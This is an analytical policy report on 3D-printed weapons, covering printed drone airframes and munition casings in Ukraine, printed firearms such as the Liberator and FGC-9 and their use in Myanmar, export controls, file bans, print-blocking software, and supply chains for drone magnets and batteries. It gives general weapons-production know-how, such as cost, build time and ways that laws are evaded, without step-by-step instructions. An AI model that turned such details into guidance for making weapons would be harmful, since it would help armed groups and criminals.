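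The two statements are compatible if "entire" in the second one refers to the airframe, which is the body, any wings, and the mounts for the other parts. The primer's evidence supports this reading. For cheap drones, it relies partly on a UNIDIR study of armed groups in Myanmar, and the passage it quotes says only that the groups print "some structural" components. The builder still has to install a motor, a battery, a flight controller, a camera and a radio in a printed airframe. A weapon also needs an explosive charge, so even a fully printed, flyable drone would not be an entire weapon system.

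The statements also differ in that one describes what armed forces do and the other what is possible. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen warn that public sources mostly show what printing can produce and give little idea of how much anyone uses it.

Manufacturers use similar language. Suckau reports that the German company Donaustahl supplied three "3D-printable" drones to Ukraine for testing, and that the American company Firestorm received $100 million in early 2025 to develop printed drones for the US Air Force. Here too, the labels presumably describe the airframe. Even the guns that enthusiasts call fully printed contain a few small parts made another way.

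### Printing for the war in Ukraine

Civilians run the largest printing effort on record. Druk Army, a Ukrainian volunteer network, reportedly delivered 11 million printed items to the front in 2024, using about 277 tons of material. The average item therefore weighed about 25 grams, far too light for a drone frame. According to Suckau, tail fins for grenades dropped from drones are among the most frequently documented printed items in Ukraine. Volunteers have also begun printing complete munition casings.

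The printers make only the shell of these weapons. Soldiers near the front fill it with explosive, which Suckau presumes they take from conventional munitions, and add a modified fuse. The volunteers also rely on industry for their equipment. Suckau mentions desktop printers from the Czech company Prusa and the Chinese companies Creality and Bambu Lab among those people have used to print military items.

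Druk Army's total works out to about 30,000 items a day. If each item took an hour to print, which is only an assumption, the network would need about 1,250 printers running day and night. That is a lot for one factory but not for hobbyists across a country, so many volunteers printing at once can make up for the slowness of a single printer. Ukrainian companies have since started supplying printed items as well.

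Foreign governments have sent Ukraine industrial printers, which have helped to keep donated weapons working but have not produced new ones. In 2023 the United States supplied what a senior Pentagon official called "industrial-size 3D printers", and Australia provided SPEE3D machines that build metal parts by spraying powder at high speed. Ukrainian forces have used such printers to make hinges for M113 armoured carriers, firing pins for M777 howitzers, and tools in inch sizes for working on American equipment. The carriers, howitzers and printers all came from abroad, and much of the metal powder probably did too.

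Printing spare parts could still bring considerable benefits. During the American invasion of Iraq, replacement parts took an average of 40 days to arrive. A 2018 simulation of heavy combat, summarized by Suckau, found that one metal printer could keep an artillery battery supplied with spare parts of up to about 1.6 litres each. Nobody has published a comparison showing whether the printers in Ukraine do as well. Suckau treats printing as a supplement to ordinary supply chains, and the known parts lists support that view.

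### American units that print in the field

In October 2026 the US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment, stationed in Germany, showed an armed drone that it said it had built itself. The drone has a reported range of up to 12 miles, or about 19 km (Morales, 2026, *US Army unit deploys drone assembled completely in-house*). The regiment also claimed to be the first to build, arm and fly such a drone without contractors' help (Udinmwen, 2026, *3D-printed bomb could give US Army squads precision strikes beyond 3 miles*).

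The only part the soldiers certainly printed was the bomb's housing, which they filled with C-4, a standard military explosive. A photo caption in Udinmwen's article identifies the aircraft as an Orqa MRM2-10, made by a Croatian company. If the caption is right, the regiment assembled and armed a drone made largely of bought parts. That is useful to an army, but "in-house" here refers to the assembly rather than the source of the parts.

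The US Air Force has gone further with airframes. In its Black Phoenix project, a team working in mobile field conditions used printers and AI-assisted design software to go from a stated need to a flying drone within 24 hours. *Fabrication at the Tactical Edge*, by two American officers (Eaton and Thomas, 2025), uses the project to argue that the armed forces should print drones close to the fighting. Based on Black Phoenix, Eaton and Thomas estimate that four drones with their payloads would cost $30,000 ($7,500 each), and that one shipping container could hold enough raw material for 500 to 1,000 drones.

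Eaton and Thomas then ask what it would take to replace 10,000 drones a month, the rate at which Ukraine has said it loses them. At 500 to 1,000 drones per container, that would take 10 to 20 containers. A C-17 transport aircraft can carry up to eight, so two or three flights a month would be enough. Eaton and Thomas estimate 10 to 20 flights, apparently because they counted one container per flight, so their case here is stronger than they claim.

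However, their estimate covers only raw material and, like Hammes's forecast, leaves out motors and batteries. These parts are small and would be fairly easy to ship, but finding suppliers would be harder, given the dependence on Chinese components that the Carnegie researchers described. Printing near the front removes the need to ship bulky airframes and lets a unit change a design overnight, but it still depends on the same factories for everything inside the airframe.

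### Limits that matter less for a weapon used once

Grand-Clément and Reinertsen consider 3D printing poorly suited to mass production because it is slower than casting and many other methods and still takes a good deal of skilled or semi-skilled labour. A factory with a settled design will usually do better with a mould. Printing is better when the design changes every few weeks, as it often does in a drone war, or when the builders have no factory.

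Printed parts also vary more than cast or machined ones. Changes in the machine, the raw material or the settings can alter a part's strength, and metal parts are especially prone to small internal flaws that are hard to detect. Engineers often have to break a part to measure its strength. This makes certification slow, and Suckau estimates that qualifying a critical aerospace component takes about five years.

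Such caution makes sense for an airliner, which carries people for decades. An FPV drone sent to attack carries nobody and flies once, so its frame does not need to resist years of wear, look smooth or pass an aviation authority's tests. The Pentagon has relaxed its requirements for printed drone components, and Eaton and Thomas argue that builders of expendable drones can trade durability for speed.

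Even so, a bad frame can be expensive, because if it breaks in flight the builder also loses the motors, battery and camera. Suppose a group builds 1,000 drones and 50 have weak frames. If it finds them before assembly, it loses some plastic and a few hours of printing. Otherwise, it loses 50 sets of the parts that are hardest to replace. Simple checks are therefore worthwhile even for a disposable weapon.

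Munitions leave less room for error because a faulty one can kill the people handling it. Suckau found no public evidence that established arms manufacturers use desktop-printed plastic casings, and thinks safety is the most likely reason. A plastic shell may crack while someone is carrying or arming it. Volunteers and soldiers in Ukraine have accepted risks that a peacetime manufacturer would not.

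A lack of skill limits metal printing more than plastic printing. Brockmann argues that making complex parts takes practice in designing for the machine, running it and cleaning up the result. One good designer can do most of the difficult work on a simple plastic part for thousands of people who download the file, but each site that prints metal parts needs its own trained staff. Eaton and Thomas estimate that a unit can set up plastic printers within days, even in the field, but that printers for metal or composites need a stable power supply and months of preparation.

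### Forecasts of printed missiles, centrifuges and bombs

Between about 2015 and 2018, much of the concern about printing was about weapons far larger than small drones. In 2015 the American defence company Raytheon announced that "the day is coming when missiles can be printed", after reportedly printing 80 per cent of a guided missile's parts. Brockmann and Kelley pointed out that the company had not identified the missile or the parts, so outsiders could not judge whether the printed parts would survive a flight.

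A decade later, the forecast has come true only for components. Suckau lists printed fins and guidance parts for Lockheed Martin's Mako hypersonic missile, and several companies are testing printed rocket motors. But Grand-Clément and Reinertsen found in 2026 that most printed missile items appeared to be parts. The clearest gains are in engines. According to Brockmann, the European rocket maker ArianeGroup replaced an injector assembled from 248 pieces with one printed as a single piece, which cut production time from three months to about 35 hours.

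These advances mainly help organizations that already know how to build rockets. Brockmann argues that a state with little industry, or a non-state group, may have no good reason to develop its own metal-printing methods when older techniques can produce adequate parts. Printing is more attractive to a programme that has engineers but cannot buy one component it needs.

The most alarming forecasts concerned nuclear weapons. In 2015 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and a co-author published an article titled "3-D printing the bomb?", and some writers worried that a state or terrorist group could print a complete weapon from a digital file. Brockmann and Kelley examined the main components and concluded that this was far beyond any credible printer. Plutonium is highly toxic and its powder can ignite in air, so printing it would be harder than shaping it by established methods. Printing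 also cannot produce the plutonium or enriched uranium that a weapon needs.

They reached a similar conclusion about centrifuges. Printing might supply some components and auxiliary equipment, but for the most demanding parts it would probably give worse results than easier methods. They were more concerned about printed explosives. That field was advancing quickly, and they thought governments should watch it.

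By October 2025, when Suckau's study was published, none of the worst-case scenarios had happened. Hammes's drone factory has not appeared either. The forecasters were often right that printers could make difficult shapes, but they paid less attention to materials, finishing and testing. Those steps are most of the work of making a missile or a centrifuge, and much less of the work of making a grenade fin. Cheap plastic printers, which drew little of the concern about missiles and bombs, have made millions of military items.

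### Which printers and metal powders need a licence

Most export controls on printers date from the same period and reflect the same worries about missiles, aircraft engines and nuclear weapons. They cover some metal printers in several indirect ways.

The MTCR's list covers production equipment that is "specially designed" for missile parts, which the regime defines as equipment that cannot make other types of component. Most metal printers can make other components, so they usually fall outside the entry, even if they may also print rocket nozzles. Custom-built printers for rocket motors are more likely to be covered.

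In 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry that names printing equipment directly. It applies to machines that make blades and similar parts for gas turbines, such as jet engines, with a specially controlled crystal structure. Several licensing officials told Brockmann that, as far as they knew, nobody had used the entry, because manufacturers had not adopted the technique. Some governments concluded they should wait for real cases before listing more printers.

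Other controls depend on a machine's components. A printer combined with a milling machine may need a licence if the milling part is accurate enough to be on a control list, and a metal printer may need one because of its laser. In December 2017 Wassenaar members raised the power threshold for certain lasers from 200 to 500 watts, so many metal printers no longer needed a licence. The entry covered lasers in general and was not aimed mainly at printer makers.

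Control lists also cover metal powders piecemeal. They include some specialized powders, such as beryllium-aluminium alloys, which have nuclear uses. But a control designed for one manufacturing method can easily miss the same material in another form. In 2018, Brockmann and Kelley found that governments controlled solid blanks of a high-strength steel used in missiles but not the powder a printer would need.

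The United States adopted a broader approach in 2024 with an interim rule that created a new export control entry for equipment designed to print metal components. *US Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Metal Additive Manufacturing*, an article in the trade publication 3DPrint.com, reports that officials would normally approve exports to many allies and refuse exports to countries such as China and Russia. It suggests that the rule could eventually affect nearly all printers, partly because users can increasingly convert plastic printers to work with metal. That seems a stretch, since the entry concerns machines designed for metal.

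Desktop printers fall below all of these thresholds. They work with ordinary plastic, lack the powerful lasers the lists describe, and cannot make the high-performance parts the regimes are meant to control. Lowering the thresholds to include them would require licences for machines that schools, dentists and hobbyists buy every day. Two of the manufacturers whose printers people have used for military items are in China, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

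Metal printers come closer to being a chokepoint. Brockmann and Kelley reported in 2018 that most manufacturers of high-end machines were in Germany, the United States, Britain, Canada and a few other European countries, and that Japan was emerging as a competitor. China has since developed printed jet engines for military drones, so the concentration has probably weakened. Controls could still slow a missile programme that needs the best machines, but they would do almost nothing to limit FPV drones, because builders can print the frame on a €200 machine or cut it from a sheet of carbon fibre.

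## 3D-printed firearms since 2013

For more than a decade, people have made guns on desktop printers, which need no export licence. Governments have responded with controls on the files, the people who share them, the printers and the ammunition. No other downloadable weapon has faced so many kinds of control for so long, so printed guns offer the best evidence of what controls can achieve once a design is public.

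### The Liberator and the export-law case

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a small Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, published the files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. Nicolin, Domit and colleagues (2026) report in *Technological Developments in Small Arms*, a UNIDIR primer, that a printer could make 15 of the pistol's 16 parts. It fired one shot at a time, and Veillon calls it brittle and notes that early printed guns often endangered the person firing them. Even so, people downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days.

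The State Department intervened within days under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to export weapons or technical data about them. Posting the files on a public website could count as an unlicensed export because foreigners could read them there. The department told Wilson to take the files down until it had decided whether the regulations applied, and he did. By then other people had copied them to websites abroad that the department had no power over.

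Officials still had not decided when Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government was violating the rights to free speech and to bear arms. The courts never settled that question. A trial judge refused to lift the restriction while the case continued, and an appeals court agreed in 2016, mainly because of the possible harm to national security. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

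The government was winning the case when the Trump administration settled it in 2018 and agreed to let Wilson publish from 1 August. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked online publication on 31 July. Wilson then sold the files directly to customers inside the United States, which the export rules did not prohibit.

In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce does not normally control published information, but it requires a licence to post a file that a printer can use directly to make a frame or receiver. The frame of a pistol, or the receiver of a rifle, houses the working parts, and American law treats it as the firearm itself. The Seattle judge blocked the transfer for gun files until an appeals court ruled in 2021 that Congress had barred judges from reviewing it.

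The legal position changed repeatedly in those eight years, but the files stayed available throughout. Export law constrained a well-known, identifiable publisher but had no effect on anonymous copies. It was also poorly suited to stopping Americans from sharing designs with one another, which worried state governments at least as much as exports did.

Meanwhile, designers improved the guns. In 2020 an anonymous group released the FGC-9, which combines printed parts with metal ones. Veillon reports that these mixed designs can now fire thousands of rounds. The instructions that come with the files have also improved greatly, and Nicolin and colleagues think this has substantially lowered the technical barriers.

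### Counting printed guns

The numbers depend on what counts as a printed gun. Suckau describes fully printed guns, which contain only a few small bought parts and usually last for a limited number of shots, and hybrids such as the FGC-9, which can approach factory-made guns in performance. But the most common type is a gun completed from a kit of ordinary gun parts and a few printed ones. Police might record one as printed, as homemade, or under the brand name on its metal parts.

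UNIDIR's *Do not try this at home!* (2025) describes a steady worldwide rise in seizures of 3D-printed guns since 2020, with the highest numbers in North America, Europe and Australia. UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) adds Latin America to the regions where production has grown. Neither report gives yearly totals, and some of the increase in seizures may come from police learning to recognize printed guns.

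Yearly US counts cover all privately made guns, not just 3D-printed ones. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites Justice Department figures on the privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and reported to the federal government. The count for 2023 was nearly 27,500, compared with about 1,600 six years earlier. The department did not specify how many were 3D-printed, and many were probably made from kits. The figures also exclude guns that police did not find or did not report.

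Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group, counts printed guns separately. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a bill that the group sponsored, Everytown found that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The bill's author quoted only the percentage, which could describe a rise from 30 guns to 330 or from 3,000 to 33,000.

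The same analysis includes a seizure that could mislead readers about how many guns had been printed. Police in Santa Rosa, California, seized three printers and 167 firearms at what the bill's author called an illegal ghost-gun operation ("ghost gun" is the usual American term for a gun without a serial number). Somebody had removed the serial numbers from 150 of the guns, so most of them presumably came from factories.

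*Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports, from state data, that California police recovered 17 per cent fewer ghost guns, printed or not, as crime guns in 2025 than in 2024, and 37 per cent fewer than in 2021. In 2022 California and the federal government tightened the rules on kits, which are physical goods sold by companies. Those rules probably helped, but firearm homicides in the state also fell by 19 per cent in 2025, so police may have had fewer crime guns of every kind to recover.

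Printed guns probably make up a small share of illicit guns, since UNIDIR places them "on the periphery of the illicit arms spectrum", but no reliable worldwide figure exists. According to police statistics that Suckau cites, the most common illicitly made firearms in the EU are converted ones, such as blank-firing pistols altered to fire live rounds. UNIDIR puts converted guns at about 40 per cent of annual seizures in the Netherlands. Criminals there can get guns more easily than by printing them, and the same is probably true of most criminals elsewhere.

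Extremists have shown more interest. UNIDIR counts at least 52 documented incidents of "extremist engagement" with printed guns between January 2017 and August 2025, or about one every two months. It does not explain how it counted them. "Engagement" could cover anything from owning a file to firing a gun, so the incidents were not necessarily attacks. The count also misses incidents that police kept secret, and it will overrepresent countries whose courts and newspapers report such cases in detail.

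Misidentification affects all these numbers. Experts whom Nicolin and colleagues consulted estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of international requests to trace a gun identify it incompletely or wrongly. Some homemade guns carry copies of a real manufacturer's markings, and many officers have no training in recognizing them.

### Printed guns in Myanmar

Myanmar is the best-documented case of fighters using printed guns in a war. After the military coup of February 2021, new resistance groups had many recruits and few weapons, and some began printing guns, mostly FGC-9s. According to Terrorism Monitor's *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar*, making one takes about two weeks and costs less than $500, not counting the printer.

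Fighters have used 3D-printed guns mainly for training, which frees scarce factory-made rifles for the front, and for hit-and-run attacks to capture better weapons. A group with no guns therefore gains a lot from its first few. If ten fighters with printed guns overrun a police post and take twenty rifles, the printed guns have served their purpose, even if nobody fires them again.

Printed guns have not replaced other arms, partly because fighters prefer factory-made weapons, which work better. Veillon lists the remaining weaknesses of printed guns as the quality of the metal parts, sustained fire, exposure to weather, and quality control. Production can also be slow. A workshop that finished one gun every two weeks would need nearly four years to arm 100 fighters. Workshops can build several guns at once, but each additional workshop is another place for the army to find, and a raid can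 expose the network behind it.

Observers differ on how significant this use is. Veillon describes insurgents who now treat making guns as a lasting capability rather than a stopgap. Terrorism Monitor found that fighters had used printed guns in only a few combat operations, and UNIDIR writes that groups in Myanmar have "experimented" with them. Much of the public evidence consists of photographs and videos that supporters posted online. These show that fighters carried printed guns in battle, but not what share of their weapons was printed. Veillon agrees that printed guns have not replaced ordinary arms trafficking on a large scale and that they are used mainly by highly motivated groups with very poor access to other weapons.

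The control that mattered most to such groups was the one on factory-made rifles. The embargo and the junta's blockades kept these rifles scarce enough that rebels were willing to spend two weeks making an inferior gun. Printing weakened the blockades but did not end the shortage.

### Removing files and punishing people who have them

Taking files down has been the least effective control. Veillon reported that a removed file can reappear within hours. Automatic filtering is hard because the instructions for a complex part can be under a thousand characters and look much like any other printing instructions. Nicolin and colleagues find that people exchange knowledge about printed guns mostly on open, mainstream websites, and less on encrypted or dark-web services. Companies that want to can therefore still make the material harder for casual searchers to find, though determined searchers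 will find it anyway.

Australia, Canada, Jamaica, North Macedonia and Singapore have made it a crime to handle digital gun files, and a similar bill is before the British Parliament, according to UNIDIR. In May 2026 New York made it a crime to distribute or sell the files, or to possess them with the intention of making guns without a manufacturer's licence, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). California relies more on civil law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that plaintiffs there can already sue anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code to people without the right licence.

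Nicolin and colleagues observe that most national laws punish people after they have made a gun, and may have had limited success in preventing them from making one. A law against gun design files lets police act earlier, when a suspect has a printer and a design but no gun. It also gives prosecutors a charge they can prove with files found on a hard drive.

The effect of banning possession of gun files on the number of 3D-printed guns is much less clear. New South Wales outlawed possession of the files in 2015, yet Australia still has some of the highest numbers of seizures. The law may have failed, or Australian police may look harder than others. Gun-rights groups oppose these laws on principle, and John Commerford of the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm told the Associated Press that such measures restrict only people who already obey the law. This is overstated, since police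 can arrest those who disobey, though they have to find them first.

In February 2026, the European Commission proposed requiring every member state to set a maximum sentence of at least two years for illicitly creating, acquiring, possessing or sharing blueprints for printed guns. The maximum would have to be at least five years for possessing illicit firearms and at least eight for making or trafficking them. Common rules would help in cross-border cases, because police in one country cannot easily get help from another where the suspect has committed no crime. They would not apply to designers in the United States, where Suckau finds the movement concentrated.

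California has also sued groups that maintain the designs. Veillon supports these lawsuits because a file alone does not make a reliable weapon. Somebody has to test the design, correct it, label the current version and answer users' questions. If a court breaks up the group that does this, old files continue to circulate, but users find it harder to tell which ones are safe. The argument is plausible, but the lawsuits are recent and Veillon does not measure their effect. Groups that lose in California may also continue under new names in another country.

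### Printers with blocking software

New York's law also made the state the first to regulate the printers themselves. Sellers there will have to equip printers with technology that blocks the printing of gun parts, unless the buyer is a licensed gun business. The requirement cannot begin before 2029, and Lieb reports that it will start later if an expert group finds the technology is not yet feasible.

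The technology compares each file with a library of known gun designs, rejects close matches, and prevents the user from bypassing the check. The June 2026 version of California's bill describes two ways to prevent this. A maker can build the check into the printer's own software, which would then examine every set of instructions it received, or build it into the slicer and make a printer that accepts instructions only from that slicer.

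Gun parts are rare among printed objects, so even accurate software would mostly block harmless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in a state print a million objects, 100 of which are gun parts. The software catches 90 of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else. It would then block about 10,000 harmless objects, which would make up more than 99 per cent of everything it blocked. For at least half of the blocked objects to be gun parts, the software could wrongly block no more than about one in 11,000 harmless objects.

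Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that ordinary pipes can resemble gun parts and warns that checking files on a remote server would expose people's private designs. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that sells shape-matching software, says the technology is ready. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. UNIDIR likewise lists circumvention, false alarms and the need for constant updates among the software's limits, and leaves open whether AI could help prevent circumvention and keep the software up to date.

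California's legislators accepted some of these limits from the beginning. The June version of the bill required the state's Department of Justice to set acceptable error rates and barred it from demanding perfect detection. The bill also set deadlines, with the main requirements applying from December 2029, and allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Amendments removed the fixed deadlines from AB 2047 before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September 2026. According to CalMatters, the final text requires the department to check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. ASTM is a private body that writes technical standards for many industries, and it has not published one for this technology. Once it does, the department has two years to write regulations, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s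 AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. The department can stop waiting if no standard has appeared by July 2029. Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, thinks ASTM is unlikely to write one and that the law would then be "effectively neutered". Stevenson writes for a 3D-printing news site and openly dislikes the bill, but the law does depend on a body that the state does not control.

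Blocking software has no results to judge yet. If it arrives, it will not affect printers that people already own, because they are exempt, as Morales (2026) reports in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*. Decker estimates that there are more than three million printers worldwide. The software might still deter a teenager with a new printer and no technical skill, and campaigners have such people in mind, since minors cannot legally buy guns. The software will do little to stop an armed group that buys its printers in another country.

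### Tracing printed guns and the UN expert group

Printed guns usually have no serial number to trace, so investigators examine the plastic. The nozzle and print bed leave fine patterns on it, and its chemical make-up may match a particular spool. If police have seized a suspect's printer, they can print a test object and compare it with the gun.

Matching a printed gun to a printer by its marks works only after police have a suspect, because no register links printers to their marks. UNIDIR describes the methods as still limited but useful in investigations and prosecutions. A research project called Secure Information Embedding and Extraction aims to hide a unique fingerprint inside each printed object, so that even a fragment could identify its source. Like blocking software, it would depend on manufacturers building it into their printers, and it would not cover older ones. Tracing could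 help convict someone who made a gun and might deter others, but it does not block printing.

Two United Nations agreements cover small arms generally: a programme of action from 2001 and a tracing instrument from 2005. Under them, states promise to control gun production and mark every weapon. Neither is a treaty, and their drafters had licensed factories and metal parts in mind. Cameroon and Ghana raised the problem of local illicit gun-making in 2008, and states have recorded concerns about 3D printing since 2015. However, states had not agreed on any recommendations about 3D printing when Nicolin and colleagues wrote their primer.

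In 2024 governments set up an expert group, open to all states, to draft recommendations on 3D-printed guns. It first met in New York in June 2026 and is due to meet again in 2028. It is also considering plastic frames, guns with interchangeable parts, and technology for keeping weapons out of the wrong hands. The group must agree its recommendations by consensus, so any one government can hold them up, as Russia does in the Wassenaar Arrangement. UNIDIR finds that intelligence on printed guns does not appear to be shared beyond regional exchanges. The least ambitious proposal before the group, and perhaps the most practical, is UNIDIR's suggestion to add this intelligence to INTERPOL's existing database of illicit firearms.

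### Ammunition and barrels

For years, the need for ammunition reassured people who worried about printed guns, because making cartridges requires precise metalwork and hazardous chemicals. Under the scarcest-part rule, a group with 100 printed guns and 3,000 cartridges can fire 30 shots from each gun, and printing another 100 guns would not increase the total.

Veillon argues that ammunition is becoming less of a barrier. Online communities now share methods for making it, and groups that experiment can improve with practice.

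Veillon also notes that home production of ammunition remains dangerous, technically demanding, inconsistent and far from industrial scale. Small-scale production is a bigger problem for ammunition than for guns because each cartridge works only once. A rebel group can manage with making a few dozen guns a year, but a few dozen cartridges would not last through one short fight. Veillon recommends controls on primers and propellants, the chemicals that ignite a cartridge and drive the bullet, because they are physical goods that governments can regulate. Controlling ammunition no longer stops a determined group completely, but it is still one of the best ways to constrain one.

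California has also begun to regulate gun barrels. Online sellers must now ship them to a licensed dealer, who hands them over in person (California Department of Justice, 2025). From July 2027, most buyers will also have to pass an eligibility check. These rules should affect people who finish printed guns with commercial parts, who are the largest group. They will affect hybrid designs much less, because the designers avoid regulated parts. Nicolin and colleagues describe several designs since 2020 that contain no regulated parts.

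Designers have generally responded to gun laws by looking for designs that don't need the parts the laws cover. The rule on ammunition has stayed effective longer than the rest because no one has found a way to do without ammunition.

### From guns to drones

Some of this experience applies directly to drones. Governments cannot recall a published drone frame design any more than they could recall the Liberator's, and a rule that covers one listed component will encourage builders to use another. Tested, well-supported designs are also valuable for drones, because a group that can download a hundred designs still needs to know which ones work.

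Printing weakens gun laws more than it weakens drone controls. Gun laws in many countries centre on the frame or receiver, which carries the serial number. In the United States, buying one counts as buying a gun, so a builder who prints that part avoids both the background check and the serial number. No comparable law centres on a drone's frame, so a builder who prints one avoids very little regulation. This is also true of the rebels in Myanmar who print drone frames as well as guns.

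Laws against files would also work badly for drones. A gun receiver has a recognizable shape and few innocent uses, yet print-blocking software would still stop many harmless jobs. A frame for an attack drone can be identical to one for a racing drone, so no software could tell them apart, and a ban on possessing the file would make criminals of hobbyists. Such laws could at most cover parts with an obvious military purpose, such as munition casings.

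Guns and drones also differ in the parts their makers have to buy. A gun needs ammunition, which officials can easily recognize and whose sale many countries already license, but a workshop can make some of it, though of poor quality. A drone needs electronics, motors and a battery. A jungle workshop cannot make camera chips or processors, but their sale is harder to control because the same chips go into phones and toys, so a customs officer cannot tell from the chip what the buyer intends.

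Drones also use up their scarce parts faster than printed guns do. One printed gun can fire thousands of cartridges, so controls on guns matter less once a group has enough guns. An FPV drone that crashes into its target can be used only once, like a cartridge, and the crash destroys its motors, battery, camera and flight controller. A group that wants to keep attacking must therefore keep buying parts, and every order gives the authorities another chance to notice the group.

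## Drone motors, magnets and batteries in the war in Ukraine

Most of the motors, batteries and electronics in one-way drones come from Chinese factories. Ukraine and Russia both buy these parts by the million, and China has tightened its export rules several times since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The war is therefore the best evidence of what export controls on drone parts can achieve when the government imposing them also governs the factories.

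### How many drones each side makes

Ukraine had seven drone makers in 2022 and more than 500 two years later, according to *Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 study by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, with the country's council of arms manufacturers. Ukrainian makers built an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022. By early 2025 a deputy defence minister put output at up to 200,000 FPV drones a month, or 2.4 million a year. The government aimed to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI. In mid-2025, three leading American makers of small multirotor drones together produced about 48,000 a year, roughly as many as Ukraine could build in a week.

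Russian figures are scarcer. President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. In September 2025 Ukraine's defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Ukraine needed 400,000 unmanned systems a month to compete with Russia. That suggests Russian output of up to 4.8 million a year, although a defence minister seeking more drones has reason to overstate the enemy's output.

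At 400,000 four-motor drones a month, either army would need 1.6 million motors a month, or about 19 million a year.

### From raw material to drone

Drone motors turn because the current in their copper coils pushes against permanent magnets. The motors have to be light, so nearly all of them use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which are far stronger for their weight than cheap ferrite ones. Neodymium is a rare-earth metal. Refiners separate it from ore, other plants turn it into alloy powder, and magnet makers press the powder and heat it until it fuses, a process called sintering. They then cut, finish and magnetize the pieces, and a motor factory fixes them into the part that spins.

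China refines 98 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to the Snake Island Institute. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* cites a US Commerce Department estimate that about 90 per cent of sintered magnets also come from China. Metal mined elsewhere usually goes to China for processing, because high capital and environmental costs drove that work out of other countries about two decades ago.

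Printers can help only a little with the last step. Tollast notes that a dedicated hobbyist can print a motor's housing and assemble the motor by hand. Making thousands of matching motors is much harder, but a drone's motors have to match because it steers by varying their relative speeds. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that Chinese manufacturers had spent 30 years getting better at this kind of production.

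The battery supply chain also starts with refining. China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 per cent of the graphite for battery anodes, according to CSIS. Chinese companies also dominate the small cells that discharge fast enough to power a quadcopter. But buyers have more choice of cells than of magnets, because Samsung and LG in South Korea, Panasonic in Japan and Molicel in Taiwan all make cells. Ukrainian workshops buy cells and assemble them into packs.

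Carbon fibre is easier to replace. The raw material comes mainly from Japan, the United States and China, and world output was nearly 150,000 tonnes in 2025. Aircraft makers cannot quickly increase the supply of the best grades, but FPV frames do not need those grades. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds drone parts at home as China weaponizes supply chain* describes DragoDrones, a two-man firm near Kharkiv that cuts frames from locally made foam plastic and prints the fasteners.

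Since 2024 both armies have also flown FPV drones that unwind an optical fibre behind them. The pilot's commands travel through the fibre, so the enemy cannot jam them. Factories draw the fibre from purified glass, and Chinese factories probably make more than half of the world's supply. According to the Kyiv Independent's *'Little by little away from China'*, the Ukrainian firm Hasta prints the spools and casings in a basement and winds the fibre on adapted lathes, but the fibre arrives through intermediaries in boxes from China's Hubei province. Russia has at least one factory that makes the fibre.

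The table shows how far Ukraine relied on imports in 2025.

| Part | Made in Ukraine | Imported | China's share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Most: over 85 per cent of surveyed firms make them or buy them locally | Most carbon-fibre sheet | One of three main producers of the raw material |
| Motors | About an eighth of current needs, from the largest maker | Most motors; all magnets | About 90 per cent of sintered magnets |
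| Batteries | Assembled packs | All cells | About two-thirds of lithium refining |
| Fibre-optic cable | Spools and winding | All the fibre | Probably more than half |

The estimate for motors assumes 200,000 FPV drones a month. Including smaller Ukrainian makers would raise the local share a little. The other imported parts, mainly chips, cameras and navigation receivers, come from more countries.

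### Magnets for a million drones

Each small drone motor contains roughly 5 to 15 grams of magnets, according to CSIS. For a million drones with four motors each, that gives:

1,000,000 × 4 × 5 g = 20 tonnes

1,000,000 × 4 × 15 g = 60 tonnes

China made about 300,000 tonnes of these magnets in 2024. If that was 80 to 90 per cent of world output, the world made 330,000 to 375,000 tonnes, and a million drones would need less than one part in 5,000 of that. Even 4.8 million drones a year would need at most 288 tonnes, about a thousandth of China's output. Most of the rest goes into products such as electric cars and wind turbines.

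Magnets are an unusual chokepoint. Drones need them, China makes nearly all of them, and nobody has a good substitute. But drones use so little magnet material that a general cut in supply would hardly affect their makers. If China halved its magnet exports, carmakers would have to close production lines, while an army could outbid them for the 60 tonnes it needed, which would fit in three ordinary shipping containers.

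Higher magnet prices would not limit the number of drones much either. One of Tollast's interviewees said that magnets from outside China were available "at ten times the cost". Assuming that ordinary magnets cost $80 a kilogram, the 20 to 60 grams in a drone would cost $1.60 to $4.80, and paying ten times as much would add $14 to $43 per drone. DragoDrones builds its drones for $300 to $600, so the increase would be unwelcome but bearable.

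China's export controls support this reasoning. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths and some neodymium magnets, which many observers saw as retaliation against Western trade measures. Approvals delayed deliveries by weeks, some rare-earth prices rose fivefold and carmakers slowed production. But that August Ukraine's largest drone motor factory, which uses Chinese magnets, was making nearly 100,000 motors a month. At that rate it would have needed no more than 1.5 tonnes of magnets a month.

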